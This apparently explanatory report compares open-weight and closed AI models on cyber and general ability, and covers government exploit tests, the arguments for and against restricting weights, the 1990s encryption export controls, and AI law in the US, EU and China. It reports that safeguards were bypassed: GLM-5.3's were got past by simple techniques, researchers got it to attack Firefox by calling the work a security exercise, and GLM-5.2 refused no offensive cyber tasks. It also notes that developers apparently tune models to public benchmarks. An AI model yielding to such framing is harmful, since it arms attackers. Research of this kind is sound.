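Researchers mostly measure the gap between open and closed models by the age of the closed models that open ones can match. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, Barry found that GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch's index of cyber ability, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a smaller average gap of four months for general ability, measured in May.

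Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag with a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, matched a score that Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two kinds of test from July. One is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The other is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to break into and move through by itself. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was closer to the closed models on the short tasks than on the range.

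| Measurement | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber range, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, general index, May 2026 | Average of the best open models since January | 4 months |
| Raschka, general index, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
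| Raschka, general index, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

Part of the difference comes from timing. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days when the weights came out, and it has grown by a day every day since because no better open model has appeared. It will drop suddenly when one does. Epoch's four-month figure averages several releases, which smooths out these jumps. Epoch's cyber figure also predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

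The gap between open and closed models also varies by subject, but not consistently. Epoch's figures suggest that open models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, released in June, rating its overall ability level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and its cyber ability level with Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. It is hard to say which field has the larger gap because the two comparisons use different models and tests.

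More worryingly, developers can prepare for public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compares results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were about four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Clark suspects in *Import AI 465* that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to well-known tests, making it perform somewhat worse elsewhere. Estimates based on public tests may therefore understate how long hosting provides protection.

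Researchers also differ in which closed models they compare open ones with. Raschka counts only closed models the public can use, and points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. This is the right comparison for measuring what an ordinary customer gains from open weights, but the wrong one for estimating how long a laboratory has known that an ability was coming.

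The choice of index can also change how the models rank. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index in October, above Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which each scored 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Raschka avoided that index because its tests change from one version to the next.

It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months in cyber ability through most of 2025, and four to seven months in July 2026. Epoch's general figure rose slightly, from around three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. The LessWrong post says the gap was smallest when DeepSeek-R1 was released in January 2025, but Raschka puts that model 130 days behind, compared with 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 the summer before.

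All these figures are historical, whereas T in the formula is a forecast for the newest closed model. In July, AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the large jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that at least one has come close. Its weights appeared about five months after Mythos 5, and AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held. However, Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead in some areas by training directly on feedback from their users.

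Open models can also become more dangerous without catching up to closed ones. If they stay five months behind while every model improves, people with open weights still gain abilities that nobody had a year earlier. Price matters too, because an attacker who can afford many attempts may prefer a cheap model that fails more often. In AISI's tests, one long run on the cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

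### The government tests of Kimi K3

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July shows how much a gap of a few months can matter. One of its tests was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, which uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs the code in web pages (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). A model gets credit for each stage it completes on the way to a full exploit, which lets the attacker run any code on the target.

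| Test | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models (average) | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 76.2% | 24% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 | Not given |
| Simulated company network, steps reached out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 | 11 |

The American average of 76.2% comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The simulated network has about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to get through. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, badly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network should be harder to attack.

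On this evidence, hosting the American models still provided important protection in July, because a person with K3 could not do what a person with unrestricted access to the best closed model could. But few people had unrestricted access. The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for the test, whereas the versions sold to the public have them on. K3's safeguards did not get in the way, so K3 may have been the more useful model for a criminal who could not get around the American filters.

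The result also has a fairly wide margin of error, because the institutes could run only some of their tests through Moonshot's service and based K3's overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone. It went out of date quickly, too. GLM-5.3 was writing full Firefox exploits by the autumn, and the score on Moonshot's own test rose from 33.3% for K3 to 81% for K3.1 Pro in about three months. A policy based on the July figures would have been wrong by November, so anyone who uses such tests to decide what to restrict has to keep repeating them.

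### What open weights are good for

Open weights let outsiders study a model without asking its developer. Qi and colleagues could measure, token by token, how shallow Llama 2's safety training was because Meta had published both the safety-trained model and its base version. AISI, which warns about open models, uses them for some of its safety research. A hosting company can give researchers deeper access, but it chooses the researchers and can change the model during an experiment.

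Open models can also help defenders when commercial filters block their work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after guardrails prevented American frontier models from helping. Trusted-access programmes should make this less common, but a company responding to a breach may not have days to wait for approval.

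Open weights have the more ordinary advantages of privacy and stability. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers sends no patient data to a provider, and nobody can retire the model or change it overnight. A foreign government cannot switch it off either, which was the worry abroad after the Fable 5 suspension.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of people whose needs hosted models could not have met. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves on phones with no signal. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code.

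These are good reasons not to ban open models in general, but they hardly apply to the strongest ones. None of Mozilla's examples needs a model that can break into a company's network, and a rule for the few most capable models would not affect any of them. The breach investigation is a better argument against restricting the top models, because the defender needed the same skills as an attacker.

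Open weights also ease the worry about concentrated power. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI* that releasing a model like Kimi K3 increases the "sovereign intelligence" available to anyone who can run it, and he expects a boom in new businesses as a result. Anthropic sells hosted models, so he is acknowledging these benefits against his commercial interest. He also expects harms that nobody can yet name.

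*The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes that restricting open weights is misdirected. That conclusion is more persuasive when an equally capable open model already exists, because attackers will use the open model while honest customers of the closed one still put up with its filters, identity checks and data retention.

### What restriction protects

A developer that is unsure how dangerous its model is has a reason to wait, because published weights cannot be recalled. Honest users lose a few months of access to the weights, and the developer may learn something in that time that changes its mind. AISI describes the release of highly cyber-capable weights as creating a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

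Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, much as Mythos Preview could. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what attackers can do, although they accept that defenders can use it too.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers think open models are unsafe, but independent results suggest its warning about GLM-5.3's ability is right. Ament and colleagues got GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox after describing the work as a security exercise, and no provider refused. Fasano and colleagues quote a separate assessment by CAISI that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open model. It is harder to tell whether attackers will gain more from the model than defenders, and Ament and colleagues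 decline to say.

The evidence is thinner in biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a nonprofit, evaluated GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. The model refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it received. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models in its comparison. Neither result shows that the model could help a novice make a pathogen.

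A delay also works differently in biology, because a software update can't protect people from a toxin. Governments can still use the time to improve DNA screening or hospital preparedness, but those improvements take years, and a gap of a few months covers only a small part of that. The case for restriction in biology therefore depends mostly on avoiding harm during the delay itself. Here H may consist almost entirely of a small chance of a very large disaster, so any estimate of it is little better than a guess.

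Hosting can still prevent some harm after an equal open model appears. Many people who misuse a chatbot are not very determined and use whatever is on their phone. To misuse an open model as large as Kimi K3, they would have to find a company that serves it without checks. The formula sets the benefit of hosting to zero as soon as T runs out, which is about right for a well-funded criminal group but underestimates how much hosting reduces casual misuse.

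### The encryption precedent

In the 1990s, the US government tried to restrict a technology that people could already get elsewhere. The law classed strong encryption software as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. From 1992 they could get quick approval if they limited the key, the secret number that unlocks a message, to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a 128-bit key is 2⁸⁸ times as hard to guess as a 40-bit one. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a 128-bit version in the US and a 40-bit version abroad.

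In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted by Netscape's weak export version in about eight days, using spare time on ordinary office and university computers. Phil Zimmermann had already released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, because the rules did not stop anyone from exporting books.

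Foreign companies filled the rest of the market. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong methods. President Clinton had already stated in a 1996 executive order that encryption exports could harm national security even where comparable products were available abroad.

That position had some basis, because most people use whatever security comes with their software and never look for anything better. In 1996, a committee of the National Research Council found that the export controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption, which helped American intelligence agencies. It also found that the controls had weakened products sold in the United States, because companies disliked maintaining two versions, and it recommended relaxing the controls gradually. In January 2000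 the government dropped most of the limits on ordinary commercial products, subject to a review, and let people publish source code online if they notified the government.

The controls did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers described two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that made web servers use the weak encryption of the 1990s. Many servers still supported it fifteen years after the rule that had made it necessary was gone.

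Restriction delayed ordinary use of encryption by several years, even though foreign equivalents were on sale, but it did very little to stop anyone who made the effort to find PGP. Similarly, once an equally capable open model exists, keeping an AI model hosted should reduce casual misuse but leave serious misuse about the same.

The comparison with encryption understates what AI developers can achieve before that point. A good programmer could write strong encryption from a published description, but only a handful of companies can train a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, so foreign equivalents arrive later and from fewer places. Encryption also mostly protects the person who uses it, so restricting it was unusually harmful. Restricting a model that can attack networks also deprives defenders of its use, but it is meant to spare them some attacks.

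### The law on hosted and open models

The United States has no general federal licence for releasing a model, hosted or open, but its export controls have restricted hosted models more than open ones. The Commerce Department used them in June 2026 to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the same regulations generally do not cover software that anyone can freely download. A January 2025 rule from the last days of the Biden administration would likewise have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models and exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

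The federal government has considered going further. Axios reported in August 2026 that the administration appeared to be looking at ways to regulate open models as they caught up with closed ones. By September, according to Mozilla, the government had debated a ban and decided against it. By contrast, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks whether they host their models or release the weights.

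The EU's AI Act partly exempts open models. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open licence does not have to write the technical documents that closed developers must prepare for regulators and for companies that build on their models. It still has to respect copyright and summarise its training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of those models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect them against theft, even if the weights are public.

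China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, regulate services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that runs a chatbot there is responsible for its content, and if the service could influence public opinion, the company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures do not apply to developing a model without offering it to the public as a service, so publishing the weights seems to create few duties by itself. Moonshot and DeepSeek still have duties for their own chatbots, as does anyone in China who builds a public service on their weights.

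| | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No general federal licence, but the government has used export controls to restrict access | Generally outside export controls once published |
| European Union | Documentation for all general-purpose models, and risk controls for the most powerful | Lighter documentation, but the same risk controls for the most powerful |
| China | Content duties for public services, and assessment and registration for many | Duties fall mainly on whoever offers a public service |

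The US government can suspend a hosted model in an afternoon, but it cannot withdraw weights that a developer has already published. A company worried about another order like the one in June therefore has some reason to release its weights openly, which is the opposite of what the officials who issued the order presumably wanted.

The EU's risk rules are better suited to open weights because they apply before a developer puts a model on the market. The European Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but if the weights were already published, this would remove them only from the developer's own site and perhaps the main repositories. All other copies would remain in use. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an American standards body that would examine frontier models for up to 30 days before release, first voluntarily and later by law. This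 review would be the last chance to stop the release of an open model, while a hosted model would also have other safeguards. However, an American body would have no power to make Moonshot or Z.ai wait for its review.
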